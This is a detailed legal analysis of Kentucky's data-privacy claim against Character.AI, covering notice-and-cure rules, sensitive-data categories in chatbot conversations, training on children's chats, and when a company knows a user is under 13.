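The argument against Kentucky is that the legislature required notice before "any" action for violation, and mentioned damages only when it described the effect of a cure. A request for a court to declare conduct unlawful and forbid it is hard to distinguish from an action for violation, whether the state describes the violation as past, present or future. The legislature also addressed future violations when it let the attorney general demand information from a business "about to engage in" one, but it made no exception to the notice rule for such cases.

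The Kentucky Attorney General's public guide to the law supports the company's side, although it is a plain-language summary and does not bind a court. It describes notice, cure and lawsuit as a fixed sequence, with no separate route for claims about future conduct.

The company's argument seems stronger. By the time Kentucky sued, the Act was in force and the state was describing the collection as "ongoing". If the collection was unlawful, the company was already violating the Act, and the notice rule applied. The state's motion to seal describes the claim in the present tense, which makes it harder for the state to argue otherwise.

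A missing notice would probably delay the claim rather than end it. The state could send a notice, wait 30 days and amend its complaint or file the claim again. If the company failed to cure the violation, the state could also seek damages, which it cannot do under Count III as it stands.

### When a court can rule in advance

If Kentucky avoids the notice rule by arguing that its claim is about the future, it must show that the claim is ready for a decision. Under KRS 418.040, a Kentucky court can declare the parties' rights when an "actual controversy" exists, even if the plaintiff seeks no other relief. In *Veith v. City of Louisville* (1962), the state's highest court said it would not decide speculative rights or duties that may or may not arise. A year later, in *Combs v. Matthews*, it accepted that an advance ruling can be proper when it would reduce the risk that a party acts wrongly.

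Kentucky can reasonably argue that the dispute is real. When the state sued, the company was running the service and held a large store of children's chats, and months of talks had failed. The Act was already in force, so the court would not have to guess whether it would ever apply.

The company can argue that the facts are still uncertain. It restricted minors' chats before the Act took effect, and the state has not identified a known child whose data it collected afterwards. Under KRS 418.065, a court may decline to issue a declaration that would not settle the dispute. A declaration that companies need consent to process a known child's data would only repeat the statute, and the company would probably agree with it but deny having such data.

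The states still see a need for a ruling despite the restriction on chats. According to Bot Mutiny, the October notice says the restriction covers only users whom the company correctly identifies as minors and excludes a feature called Stories. The notice also says the restriction is voluntary, so the company or a buyer could reverse it. These points help justify an order against future conduct, but they do not show that any of the company's remaining users were known children.

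A more specific declaration would be more useful. For example, the court could decide whether the company must obtain parental consent before it uses the stored chats of someone who gave their age as 11 at sign-up. The answer would depend on existing records rather than predictions. Count III is broad enough to allow such a ruling, but the state has not asked for one in those terms.

### Chats from before 2026

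Under KRS 446.080(3), no Kentucky statute "shall be construed to be retroactive, unless expressly so declared". The Data Protection Act contains no such declaration. If the company collected a child's chats in 2024, that did not violate the Act, although it may have violated other laws. This is why Kentucky limited Count III to future conduct.

In *Landgraf v. USI Film Products* (1994), the US Supreme Court said a law is retroactive if it attaches new legal consequences to events completed before its enactment. A law is not retroactive merely because it applies to something that existed before it. Kentucky courts do not have to follow *Landgraf* when they interpret state law, but its test is useful for considering whether applying the law to old chats would be retroactive.

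Because storage counts as processing, a company that keeps a 2023 chat on its servers in 2026 is processing it in 2026. Character.AI could object that the state is using storage to punish it for the original collection. Kentucky could reply that the Act governs only what the company does with the chats now, and that the company had almost 21 months between the governor's signature and the effective date to delete them or ask parents for consent.

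Even if storage counts, the state must identify the duty the company broke. For a known child's data, that duty comes from COPPA. Its consent rule covers collecting, using and disclosing information, and a separate rule limits how long a company may keep it. If an old chat just sits on a server, the limit on keeping data could be more relevant than the consent rule. In Count III, the state mentions consent and disclosures but not how long the company kept the data.

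COPPA also weakens any complaint about unfair surprise, because it has applied since 2000, more than two decades before Character.AI opened to the public. If the company knew in 2023 that a user was 11, federal law already required it to obtain a parent's consent. Kentucky's Act added a new enforcer and new remedies for that existing duty.

Someone who was 12 when they wrote a chat in early 2023 was 15 by early 2026, and the chat may still be in storage. The Act protects personal data "collected from a known child", which suggests that the child's age at the time of collection matters and that the chat would remain sensitive data as the child grows up. The company could argue that nobody was a "known child" under Kentucky law until the definition took effect in 2026. No Kentucky appellate court appears to have decided the question.

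Timing also matters for training. If the company used 2023 chats in a training run that began in March 2026, that would be new processing, because it would have copied and analysed the chats after the Act took effect. If it finished training a model in 2024, that training falls outside the Act. Running the model in 2026 would process a child's data only if its parameters still contained information that someone could reasonably link to the child.

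The state would therefore need to know when each training run happened and which chats it used. The complaint's allegation about repurposed chats is undated and seems to describe past training, though company records might show that training on stored chats continued in 2026. Without such evidence, Count III is stronger as a claim about keeping and using children's chats than as a claim about the existing model.

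### What the state could win

The Data Protection Act has a higher maximum payment than the Consumer Protection Act, but the state is not seeking it. The Data Protection Act allows up to $7,500 for each "continued violation", meaning one that persists after the cure period or breaks the company's written promise. The statute describes the payment as damages, while the attorney general's guide describes it as a civil penalty. The Consumer Protection Act's maximum is $2,000 and applies without a cure period.

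Suppose the company unlawfully processed the data of 1,000 Kentucky children, and the court counted one violation for each child.

| Claim | Calculation | Maximum | Does the state seek it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data Protection Act, after notice and a failed cure | 1,000 × $7,500 | $7.5 million | No |
| Consumer Protection Act, if every violation was wilful | 1,000 × $2,000 | $2 million | Yes |
| Count III as filed | Declaration and injunction only | $0 | Yes |

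A cure could reduce the first figure. If the company deleted the data of 600 children within the 30 days and gave the required written promise, a court might find that violations continued for only the other 400. The maximum would then be $3 million. If the company cured all 1,000 violations and kept its promise, the state could collect no damages under the Act.

The result also depends on how the court counts violations, which the Act does not explain. If collecting a child's data and training on it were separate violations, both maximum figures would double, to $15 million and $4 million. If every chat were a violation and each child had 50 chats, they would rise to $375 million and $100 million. The court could award much less than these maximums.

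Kentucky may have chosen to give up the larger payment to avoid the notice rule. The state also uses the Data Protection Act indirectly in its first count. Paragraph 127 cites the statutes behind Counts III and IV as evidence of Kentucky public policy, to support the state's argument that the company's conduct was unfair under the Consumer Protection Act. If a court accepts that argument, the state could rely on the Data Protection Act's standards while seeking penalties under the Consumer Protection Act.

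The enforcement section of Kentucky's Data Protection Act does not use the word "injunction". Virginia's act, on which legislators largely modelled Kentucky's, expressly allows its attorney general to seek one. Kentucky's section lets the attorney general sue to enforce the Act and recover his costs and "any other relief ordered by the court". A court could easily read that phrase to include an injunction. But the phrase applies to actions brought under the Act, so relying on it would make it harder for Kentucky to argue that Count III falls outside the notice rule.

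The state does not ask the court, in Count III or in its final list of requests, to order the deletion of children's chats or of models trained on them. But an injunction against further unlawful processing could force the company to contact parents or delete the chats, if storing a known child's chats counts as processing and the company has no valid consent for them.

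## Is what a user tells a chatbot personal or sensitive data under the Act?

A chat that Character Technologies stores with a user's account is almost certainly personal data under the Data Protection Act, so the company has basic duties in handling it whatever the user's age. The chat is sensitive data only if it fits one of the Act's listed categories. Those include a health diagnosis but not health in general, so they may not cover much of what a teenager confides to a chatbot. In Count III, Kentucky relies on only one category, data from known children under 13.

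### Why a stored chat is personal data

Under the Act, personal data is information that is linked or reasonably linkable to an identified or identifiable person, meaning someone who "can be readily identified directly or indirectly". Chats usually meet this test because the user's account connects them to an email address and, for subscribers, to a payment. The subject of the chat makes no difference, so even a request for a joke is personal data if the company can trace it to a particular user.

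The chatbot's replies are part of the same record. If a character wishes a user luck with Friday's hearing test, that reply contains information about the user, even though a model generated it.

Data from a user who signs up with an invented name and a throwaway email address is harder to classify. The company may still be able to identify her through her device, her IP address or what she writes about her school and town. But the company could argue that she is not "readily" identifiable if finding her would take investigation.

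The Act excludes from personal data any information that a business reasonably believes the consumer made available to the general public through widely distributed media. Character.AI users publish characters, and if a teenager bases a public character on herself, the company could argue that the character's description is no longer personal data. The argument would not apply to her private chats.

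Chats also contain data about people who have never used the service. If a girl writes that her brother has diabetes, the company holds health data about him, and he is a Kentucky consumer too. The Act requires consent from the consumer the sensitive data is about, so on a literal reading the company would need the brother's consent rather than hers, a requirement no company could easily meet.

### De-identified and pseudonymous logs

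Data are de-identified if nobody can reasonably link them to an identifiable person or to that person's device. The Kentucky General Assembly's *De-identifiable data requirements* (2024) also requires a company that holds such data to take reasonable measures to keep the data from being associated with a person, publicly commit not to re-identify them, and bind anyone who receives them to comply with the Act.

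Pseudonymous data are still personal data. Suppose the company labels a chat log "user 48213" and keeps the list that matches numbers to email addresses in a separate, protected database. It could then refuse a request to see or delete the numbered copy, because consumers' rights do not cover pseudonymous data held this way. The rest of the Act would still apply, including the security duty and the consent rule for sensitive data.

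Destroying the list would not necessarily make the log de-identified, because the text may reveal who wrote it. In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) collected complete ChatGPT histories from 1,057 adults in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, and removed messages in which people stated traits such as age, gender or religion. They then asked a language model, Llama 3.3, to infer each person's country, gender and age bracket from the remaining messages.

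On a scale where 1 is perfect, the model scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age. Always guessing the most common answer would have scored 0.26, 0.52 and 0.23.

The model inferred traits rather than names, and knowing that a writer is a young man in India does not identify him. The experiment therefore does not prove that scrubbed logs are personal data under Kentucky's definition, but it suggests that deleting names is a weak safeguard, since each trait reduces the number of people who could have written the chat. Character Technologies says it takes steps to remove personal information before training, but the Act's test is whether someone could still reasonably link the result to a user.

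### The categories of sensitive data

The table applies each category to chats. The examples are invented, and the health category needs a longer discussion.

| Category | Probably sensitive | Probably not sensitive |
|---|---|---|
| Racial or ethnic origin | A user says her family is Cherokee | A user asks about Cherokee history for homework |
| Religious beliefs | A user says he is fasting for Ramadan | A user asks when Ramadan starts |
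| Sexual orientation | An adult user says he is gay | A user discusses a gay character in a novel |
| Citizenship or immigration status | A user says she is waiting for a green card | A user asks how visas work |
| Mental or physical health diagnosis | A user says a doctor told him he has asthma | A user asks what asthma is |
| Genetic or biometric data used to identify a person | A voiceprint that the company uses to recognise a caller | An ordinary recording of a voice call |
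| Precise geolocation | A phone's satellite position, accurate to within 1,750 feet | A home address typed in a chat |
| Data from a known child | Anything collected from a user the company knows is under 13 | The same messages from a 13-year-old |

A typed home address is ordinary personal data because the legislature excluded "the content of communications" from precise geolocation data. This is true even though an address can locate a child more exactly than a phone signal.

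The list also omits many other private subjects, including family conflict, money, political views, drug use and sex life as distinct from sexual orientation. A teenager's account of her parents' divorce, for example, is not sensitive data under the Act.

Except in the category for known children, the definition of sensitive data does not depend on what the company knows. If a chat log contains a diagnosis, the company is storing sensitive data even if no employee has read it. A business that collects health data through a form can ask for consent beside the relevant question. A chatbot company cannot predict which message will contain a diagnosis, so it would have to ask for consent in advance or detect such messages as they arrive.

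### What counts as a health diagnosis?

Sensitive data include personal data "indicating" a "mental or physical health diagnosis". The Act does not define *diagnosis*, and the Kentucky Attorney General repeats the phrase in his public guide without explaining it. No Kentucky appellate court appears to have interpreted it. Its meaning matters most for a user's report of a diagnosis, a user's description of feelings, and a model's inference from the chats.

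The statement "I have been diagnosed with depression" almost certainly qualifies as sensitive data, since it reports a diagnosis. The company could object that it cannot verify the statement, or that the user may be playing a part. The second objection has some force on a service built for role-play, where a user writing as a wounded knight is not describing his own injury. But the Act does not require a medical record or other proof, and a sincere statement indicates a diagnosis even if the company has not checked it.

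Indiana's narrower definition covers a diagnosis "made by a health care provider", according to FindLaw's *Indiana Code Title 24. Trade Regulation § 24-15-2-28* (2024). Kentucky's lawmakers did not include those words, although Indiana's text already existed when they took up their bill. That omission helps a user who writes "I'm sure I have depression" without having seen a doctor, because her statement would probably fall outside Indiana's definition.

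The argument that **"I feel hopeless"** counts as sensitive data rests on the Act's word *indicating*. This may be looser than *revealing*, the word in Indiana's law, since a symptom can indicate an illness without revealing a diagnosis. Hopelessness is a recognised symptom of depression. If a user repeats the statement for weeks and mentions a therapist and a prescription, the record as a whole points to a diagnosis even if she never names one.

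The argument against treating a user's description of their mood as sensitive data is that a feeling is not a diagnosis, since people without any illness feel hopeless after a bad exam or a break-up. The Act's definition of *profiling* supports this reading. It refers to predictions about a person's "health", so legislators knew how to write a wider term. If *diagnosis* covered every description of mood, it would mean the same as *health*.

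The company has the better argument about a single sentence of this kind. Zaman and Garimella drew a similar distinction when sorting chat messages, noting that descriptions of fear or detachment do not by themselves establish a diagnosis. They were classifying data for research, not interpreting a statute, but a court could find the distinction natural. A long record of symptoms and treatment is a closer case, and the word *indicating* favours the state there.

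**A model's inference of depression.** Suppose a user never mentions an illness, but software reads her chats and adds the label "likely depression" to her account. The label is personal data because the company has linked it to her. It also seems to indicate a diagnosis, even if it is wrong, because "diagnosis" ordinarily means identifying an illness from its signs, and the software did that.

The company could reply that "diagnosis" is a medical term and only a qualified person can make one. Under KRS 446.080(4), Kentucky courts give words their common meaning but give technical words their technical one, so a court could read "diagnosis" either way. The company could also argue that a probability score is a guess about someone's mood rather than a finding about their health.

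The state's reading is stronger when the stored label names a condition. The Act does not require a health care provider to make the diagnosis, and a company that sorts users by suspected illness creates the danger the sensitive data category is meant to prevent. The reading is weaker for a vague label such as "sad", and it fails if the model writes a sympathetic reply without recording any conclusion.

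Chatbot services do store conclusions of this kind. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) examined 7,051 entries in ChatGPT's saved memory, which carries facts about users from one chat to another. Users had explicitly asked for fewer than 5% of the entries. In some of the paper's examples, ChatGPT turned a passing question about symptoms into a lasting description of the user's health. Zaman and Hoque chose these examples without measuring how often this happened, and they did not study Character.AI. However, Character Technologies' policy allows the company to draw sensitive inferences about users.

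Other states have avoided part of the problem with broader wording. New Jersey's privacy act covers a "mental or physical health condition, treatment, or diagnosis", and Connecticut's covers both conditions and diagnoses. In New Jersey, a user who mentions taking medicine for anxiety has disclosed a treatment, whether or not she also disclosed a diagnosis. A symptom described over several weeks is easier to call a condition than a diagnosis. But even under these broader laws, "I feel hopeless" might not count, because it could be an ordinary remark about a bad day.

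The Act exempts health records, but this should not help Character.AI. The exemption covers only records that a health care provider keeps because of a professional relationship with the patient. A character posing as a therapist is not a provider, so the Act still covers a user's chats with it.

The health-related statements that the Kentucky Attorney General describes in paragraphs 132 and 141 do not necessarily indicate a diagnosis. The state would need evidence of chats that indicate one to use the health category.

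### How often do people disclose sensitive information?

Recent studies of real conversations suggest that personal disclosures are common but only a minority fall within categories like Kentucky's. Zaman and Garimella used Llama 3.3 to classify 1,242,109 user messages to ChatGPT. The model found personal information in 428,865 (34.5%) and assigned each of these to one of 20 categories. The table converts the shares for the most relevant categories into shares of all messages.

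| Category in the study | Share of messages with personal information | Share of all messages |
|---|---|---|
| Physical health and diagnosis | 3.87% | 1.34% |
| Religion | 2.98% | 1.03% |
| Ethnicity and citizenship | 2.40% | 0.83% |
| Mental health | 1.42% | 0.49% |
| Sexual orientation | 0.11% | 0.04% |
| **Total of the five categories above** | **10.78%** | **3.72%** |
| Mental state, personality and mood | 11.60% | 4.01% |

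The five categories closest to Kentucky's list make up about 3.7% of all messages. This figure overstates the match, because the two health categories include statements that do not indicate a diagnosis. Messages about mental state, personality and mood are slightly more common than all five categories combined, so whether the Act protects statements like "I feel hopeless" affects a large share of what people disclose.

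The rates are higher for whole conversations, which contain many messages. Zaman and Hoque analysed 179,057 conversations from the same group of donors, so their study is not independent confirmation. They found personal health information in about 21%. Most of it was low-risk, such as an exercise routine or an age given with a fitness question. About 3.6% of conversations carried a high or extreme privacy risk, for example by naming a hospital or a stigmatised condition. Two researchers checked 200 of the model's classifications and judged 94% correct.

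Another study, *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), found personal data in 35% of its participants' conversations, and in more than half of those about health (51%) or mental health. Participants also disclosed more when they treated ChatGPT as a companion, which is how many people use Character.AI.

*Trust No Bot*, a 2024 study by Niloofar Mireshghallah and colleagues, examined public collections of chatbot conversations. According to *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025), the study found that users often shared health conditions, email addresses, locations and even passport numbers.

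These studies are not a sound basis for estimating how often Kentucky teenagers disclose personal information on Character.AI. They examined other chatbots, and Zaman and his co-authors recruited only adults outside the United States. Teenagers talking to characters that act as friends might disclose more than adults asking for help with work, but they also write a lot of fiction, which a classifier could mistake for fact.

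### The duties that cover every chat

The Act imposes several duties on companies that apply to all personal data, sensitive or not. One is to collect only data that are "adequate, relevant, and reasonably necessary" for the purposes the company has disclosed. A chatbot needs the text of a conversation to respond, but the need for a user's contact list or a permanent record of every pause in her typing is less obvious.

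Under the law, whether data collection is necessary depends on the purposes the company itself states. If the company tells users that it collects chats to reply to them and to develop new models, it can argue that it needs a very large archive for the second purpose. The rule therefore restrains companies that state narrow purposes more than those that state broad ones.

Security measures must suit the volume and nature of the data. A company that stores millions of intimate chats should need stronger protection than a shop that stores customers' shoe sizes, even if most of the chats are not legally sensitive. The privacy notice must be accessible, clear and meaningful. It must state what kinds of data the company processes and why, what kinds it shares and with whom, and how consumers can use their rights.

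Under the Kentucky General Assembly's *Consumer rights request*, the company has 45 days to respond when a user asks to see, correct or delete her data, and can take another 45 if the request is complex. If it refuses, she can appeal to the company and then complain to the attorney general. The right to delete covers data "provided by or obtained about" the user, so it should include inferences the company has stored about her as well as her own messages.

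A parent can exercise these rights only for a child under 13, so a 15-year-old must make her own requests. The Act also gives users no right to opt out of training.

Kentucky pleads none of these general duties in Count III, except perhaps the duty to give notice.

### Eight messages from a 15-year-old

Suppose a 15-year-old in Kentucky gives her true age and sends the following messages over a week. The company stores them with her account and later wants to use them to train a model. The general duties apply to every message, and the last column shows whether training on that message would also need consent for sensitive data.

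| Message | Status | Additional duty before training |
|---|---|---|
| "Can you talk like a pirate today?" | Ordinary | None |
| "I play clarinet at the high school on Elm Street." | Ordinary, because a place named in a message is not precise geolocation data | None |
| "We're Bosnian, and my grandma is teaching me to cook." | Sensitive: ethnic origin | Get her consent |
| "I'm fasting for Ramadan, so I'm sleepy." | Sensitive: religious belief | Get her consent |
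| "The doctor says my cough is asthma." | Sensitive: health diagnosis | Get her consent |
| "I have to use my inhaler before band practice." | Disputed: a treatment that suggests a diagnosis | Get her consent if the line indicates asthma |
| "I'm so nervous about the concert." | Disputed, but probably ordinary | Probably none |
| "My brother takes insulin at lunch." | Disputed: it suggests a diagnosis, but the brother may not be identifiable | Get the brother's consent if the line is sensitive data about him |

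The message about the inhaler is only a clue that the girl has asthma, but when it is stored beside the message about the doctor, it is part of a record of a girl with asthma. The company would find it difficult to treat the two messages differently.

The company does not need separate consent to reply to these messages. Under the Kentucky General Assembly's *Construction of KRS 367.3611 to 367.3629*, nothing in the Act restricts a business from providing a service a consumer specifically requested. Another exception allows immediate steps to protect someone's life or physical safety, so the consent rule would not stop a company from detecting that a user is in danger. Neither exception obviously covers training, which the girl did not request.

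She could give her own consent to training, since the Act sets no higher age for consent. It would have to be specific and informed. Typing the message about asthma is a deliberate act, but it does not show that she agreed to training. It is also doubtful that clicking "accept" on general terms of use would be enough, although Kentucky's definition does not expressly rule it out.

The company could ask all users for consent, filter out sensitive messages before training, or exclude teenagers' chats. Filtering would be difficult because the disputed lines look ordinary. If the girl were 12 and the company knew it, all eight messages would be sensitive.

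### Is training a compatible use?

The consent rule for new purposes applies to training only if training is incompatible with the purposes the company disclosed. The Act does not define *compatible*, so whether the rule applies depends heavily on what the company told users when it collected their chats.

Character Technologies' privacy policy has allowed training since at least August 2025. For chats collected under that policy, training is a disclosed purpose, so the rule on new purposes does little to protect users. The state would have to argue that the notice was not clear or meaningful enough to count as disclosure.

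Older chats could raise the question of whether training is compatible with the purpose the company disclosed. If an earlier policy said only that the company used chats to provide the service, the company could argue that training serves that purpose because learning from conversations improves the model's replies. It could also argue that users expect software to improve and that training does not expose their messages to other people as publication would.

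Kentucky could answer that the user shared her messages to get a reply, whereas training serves future customers and the company's revenue. Training, unlike a reply, also has lasting effects, because the company cannot easily remove one person's messages from a trained model. The state's argument is better if the policy mentioned only providing the service. Many policies also mention improving it, which would make the company's argument much stronger.

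The company may not need to win the argument on compatibility, because the Act's obligations do not restrict a business from using data for "internal research to develop, improve, or repair products, services, or technology". This exception is probably the company's best defence of training under the Act, since fine-tuning a model on chats improves a product. It applies to all of a controller's obligations, so it could override the consent rule for sensitive data as well as the rule on new purposes.

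The state could respond that a company is building a product, not doing research, when it uses millions of chats to train the model it offers to subscribers. Research might involve studying a sample of chats to learn why users abandon a character. The use may not be purely internal either, since the public uses the model and it can sometimes reproduce parts of its training data.

New Jersey has the same exception for internal research, and its regulators proposed a rule in June 2025 to settle this question. The rule would count using data to train artificial intelligence as internal research only if the consumer had affirmatively consented, according to WilmerHale's *New Jersey Announces Proposed Rules under the State’s Comprehensive Privacy Law* (2025). The Centre for Information Policy Leadership, a privacy think tank, responded by asking the state to allow training without that consent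 (CIPL 2025).

Kentucky could cite New Jersey's proposed rule to show that regulators reading the same words concluded that training is not research. Character.AI could respond that New Jersey would not have needed a new rule if the words already excluded training. Kentucky's Act has no such rule, and a Kentucky court would not have to follow New Jersey's.

Even if training counts as research, a company must prove that it qualifies for the exception and that its use of the data is necessary, proportionate and limited to the research purpose. It must also reduce foreseeable risks to consumers. These conditions are hardest to meet for sensitive messages. A company might show that it needs millions of conversations to improve its model, but it would struggle to show that it needs a particular girl's asthma diagnosis, which it could have removed. It also could not keep chats under the research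 exception and then use them for advertising, unless another part of the Act allowed that.

### Impact assessments

The Kentucky General Assembly's *Data protection impact assessment* requires a company to assess in writing its processing of sensitive data, targeted advertising, sale of personal data, risky profiling, and any other processing that presents "a heightened risk of harm to consumers". The company must consider its safeguards and what consumers reasonably expect.

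The last category could matter more for chatbots than the list of sensitive data. Training on teenagers' accounts of loneliness may not involve a diagnosis but could still carry a heightened risk. The company would then have to assess that risk, even though it did not need the teenagers' consent.

The duty applies to processing activities "created or generated on or after June 1, 2026". It would clearly cover a feature launched in July 2026 that analysed users' moods, but probably not routine storage that began in 2022. A training run in July 2026 that used old chats is harder to classify, because the company could call it a continuation of earlier training, while the state could call each run a new activity. The state's view seems better if the run used a new model or new kinds of data.

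Kentucky could not have alleged a breach of this duty in January 2026 because the duty did not begin until nearly five months later. The attorney general can now demand any assessment relevant to an investigation. An assessment of how the company trained its models on chats could show which data it used, what risks it recognised and whether it considered leaving out minors' messages. The public would not see the assessment, because the Act makes assessments confidential and exempts them from the state's open records law.

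## When does a company know that a user is under thirteen?

A company knows that a user is under 13 if the user gives it a birth date that shows this, or if an employee learns the child's age in some other way. The law is less settled when the company's software only estimates that a user is under 13, or when a child mentions their age to a chatbot. Under the Data Protection Act, everything a company collects from a child it knows is under 13 is sensitive data, but if the child passes as an adult, the data gets only the protection given to an adult's. No public evidence yet shows how many Character.AI users the company knew were under 13, in Kentucky or elsewhere.

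### The wording of the Act

The Kentucky General Assembly took the Act's definition of a child from COPPA but did not define *known*. To hold the company to COPPA's rules on notice, consent and retention under the Kentucky Act, the state must first show that the company knew the user was a child.

In law, a company has actual knowledge of a fact if it is aware of it, and constructive knowledge if a reasonable company in its position would have been. Wilful blindness lies between the two. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the US Supreme Court treated a company as knowing a fact if it believed the fact was highly probable and deliberately avoided confirming it.

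In ordinary usage, a known child is a user the company actually knows is a child. The Kentucky Attorney General alleges that the defendants "knew or should have known" about dangers in the product (paragraphs 9 and 95), but the Act has no "should have known" standard for a child's age. Kentucky could ask a court to treat wilful blindness as knowledge, as the Supreme Court has done. The state would then need evidence that the company suspected particular users were under 13 and chose not to find out.

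### When COPPA applies

COPPA applies when a service is directed to children or when its operator has actual knowledge that a user is under 13. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces COPPA, decides whether a service is directed to children by looking at features such as its subject matter, animated characters, music and advertising, along with evidence about its actual and intended audience. If children are the main audience, the operator must treat every user as a child. If they are a secondary audience, the operator may ask users' ages in a neutral way and apply COPPA's protections only to those under 13.

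COPPA does not require the operator of a general-audience service to investigate users' ages. The FTC's guidance lets the operator rely on the ages that users enter, even if some are false. If it later learns that a particular user is under 13, it must meet COPPA's notice and consent requirements for that child.

Neither COPPA nor the FTC's rule defines actual knowledge. When the FTC issued the original rule in 1999, it said that an operator has actual knowledge if, for example, it learns a child's age or grade from a registration form or from a concerned parent. In 2014 the review site Yelp paid $450,000 to settle FTC allegations that it had collected information from people who had entered birth dates at registration showing they were under 13. The FTC treated those dates as actual knowledge, even though Yelp was not a children's service. The settlement suggests that a company cannot avoid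 knowledge by not reading its own records, though it is not a court ruling.

### Does "known" cover a service directed to children?

Kentucky's complaint contains evidence that Character.AI appeals to young children. The service hosted characters from *Paw Patrol*, *Bluey* and *Sesame Street* (paragraph 5), and the state alleges that the company knew it would attract children under 13 (paragraph 130). If running a child-directed service were enough to meet the "known" requirement, Kentucky would not have to prove what the company knew about each user.

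The statute's wording favours the company. COPPA applies if a service is directed to children or if its operator has actual knowledge that a user is a child. Kentucky's law uses only the word "known", which resembles the second test. It adopts COPPA's definition of a child but not its definition of a child-directed service. It requires companies to follow COPPA only when handling data from a known child, so a court cannot easily use that requirement to decide who counts as a known child.

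Kentucky could respond that this reading has the odd result of letting the publisher of an alphabet game for four-year-olds avoid the children's rule by never asking anyone's age. A court might avoid that result without importing the whole federal test, because the publisher of such a game knows that its players are children. The heading of the Act's scope section in the Kentucky General Assembly's *2025 Kentucky Revised Statutes* (2025) mentions "Compliance with federal children's online privacy laws", which gives some support to reading the two laws together, but a heading is weak evidence of what the operative words mean.

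Character.AI is much harder to describe as a children's service than an alphabet game is, because most of its accounts have a declared adult age. The company can know that some users are children without knowing which ones.

The state might do better with individual characters. COPPA covers a child-directed "portion" of a service, so Kentucky could argue that a chat with a cartoon puppy from a preschool programme is such a portion, even if the wider service is for adults. Count III does not make this argument, and Character.AI could reply that adults also use cartoon characters for parody and fiction. Even if Kentucky won the argument under COPPA, it would still have to fit the result within the phrase "known child".

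COPPA allows state attorneys general to sue in federal court, where Kentucky could rely on either trigger, but Coleman expressly disclaimed federal claims in this lawsuit. The argument that COPPA displaces part of his state claim is a separate defence.

### What the complaint shows about the company's knowledge

Kentucky's most useful allegation is that the company's usage figures separate out "declared minors and children under 13" (paragraph 32). If the company built the under-13 group from birth dates in individual accounts, it has a list of known children or could produce one with a simple database search. Yelp's settlement suggests the FTC would treat those records as actual knowledge.

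The same words could describe something less useful, such as an estimate of the audience's age profile based on surveys or a market research firm's samples. An estimate that 2% of users are under 13 establishes that children are present, but it does not identify them. The sentence also leaves unclear whether the children under 13 had declared their ages or the company had estimated them.

The state separately alleges that the company stores the ages users declare (paragraph 36), and other allegations suggest that it used them to run the service. In October 2024 the company announced changes to its models for minors (paragraph 104), and in December it restricted which characters minors could reach and stopped them from creating public ones (paragraph 106). To apply such settings, the software must check an age field in each account, so it is difficult for the company to claim it did not know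 the ages users declared.

In paragraph 62, the state alleges that until late 2025 Character.AI relied solely on the birth date a user typed, without verifying it. A child could enter a false date and bypass "limitations (if any) on child accounts". This is good evidence of weak protection, but it also helps the company on accounts with false ages, because a company that believed a false birth date did not know the child's true age.

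The words "if any" also show a gap in the state's case. If the sign-up page rejected everyone who entered an age under 13, very few active accounts would have such an age, so the under-13 group in paragraph 32 would be hard to explain. If the page accepted them, the company knowingly opened accounts for children. A record of how the page worked between 2022 and 2025 would help settle this.

Records of failed sign-ups could also be evidence that the company knew a user was under thirteen. Suppose a child enters a birth date that makes her 11, is refused, and immediately tries again from the same phone as a 19-year-old. If the company linked the two attempts, it would have a strong reason to doubt the second date, and Kentucky would have a plausible case of wilful blindness if the company deliberately ignored them. The FTC advises services that ask users' ages to use technical measures, such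 as a cookie, to stop children from going back and changing their answer. The complaint does not describe any repeated sign-up attempts or how the company handled them.

In paragraph 113, Kentucky criticises the earlier safeguards by suggesting that the company does not know which of its users are minors. In response to Count III, the company could quote the state's own words to argue that it lacks this knowledge, at least for users who gave false ages.

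The complaint also mentions reports that reached the company directly. According to Horwitz, a user told the help centre in March 2025 that a chatbot had called the user "just a kid". The help centre sent an automated reply promising to look into the report (paragraph 109). A minor submitted another report in June 2025 (paragraph 110). Such a report could give the company knowledge of the sender's age if it stated that age and an employee read it. A chatbot's use of "kid" proves little, since a model can use the word for a teenager, an adult or a fictional character.

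### The age figures made public in October

Users who declared themselves minors held 2.1 million of the 21.6 million US accounts that the state attorneys general cited in October, or roughly 10%. No public figure shows how many of these users were under 13, so it could be many or almost none.

The actual number of minors' accounts is probably higher. According to Bot Mutiny, the states told the bankruptcy court that weak age checks from 2022 through 2025 had probably led the company to misclassify "significant under-18 user data" as adult data. If minors held 5% of the 19.5 million accounts without a declared age under 18, they would have another 975,000. The 5% is an illustration, as the states published no estimate.

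This argument both helps and hurts Count III. If the company mistook more children for adults, its age checks were worse, but it also knew about fewer children. Kentucky can use the misclassified accounts to argue under the older Consumer Protection Act that the company treated children unfairly. Under the Data Protection Act, it needs the under-13 accounts that the company had classified correctly.

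### Age assurance since November 2025

On 29 October 2025, Character Technologies announced that it would remove open-ended chat for users under 18 by 25 November. Until then, it limited their chat time, starting at two hours a day. Minors could still use features such as Stories, in which a user chooses characters and a scenario and the software generates the story.

Character.AI said it had built its own age assurance model and would combine it with outside tools, including some from Persona, an identity verification company. The model analyses how a person behaves on the service. Character.AI's chief executive, Karandeep Anand, said the company would use facial analysis and identity documents if the other methods failed. An adult whom the model mistakes for a minor can use these checks to regain access to open-ended chat.

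Character Technologies does not appear to have published the model's error rates, or a full list of its signals and how it weighs them. Without that information, outsiders cannot tell how many minors the model misses or how many adults it wrongly restricts. Kentucky alleges that the checks are ineffective and that children know how to get around them (paragraph 113). The *60 Minutes* researchers successfully used a false age, which supports the claim that the system can fail, but one test does not show how often it does.

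The company's policy also draws its age line at 18, while Count III concerns children under 13. The model mainly separates adults from minors, because only adults may use open-ended chat. A correct "under 18" label does not show whether the user is 11 or 16. Unless the company also estimates whether users are under 13, the new system may identify many minors without identifying any known children.

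Facial analysis has limited precision around age 13. In 2024 the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government laboratory, reported that the best software it tested on a set of visa photographs misjudged age by about three years on average. An error of that size could lead the software to estimate an 11-year-old's age as 14. An identity document is more exact, but many 11-year-olds do not have one.

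### Does an age estimate create knowledge?

An age estimate is evidence of a user's age, and its value depends on how often it is wrong. Suppose 20 of 1,000 users are under 13, and a model flags 18 of them but also wrongly flags 49 (5%) of the other 980. Only 18 of the 67 flagged users, about 27%, are under 13. The company would have reason to check those accounts, but it would be odd to say it knew that all 67 users were under 13.

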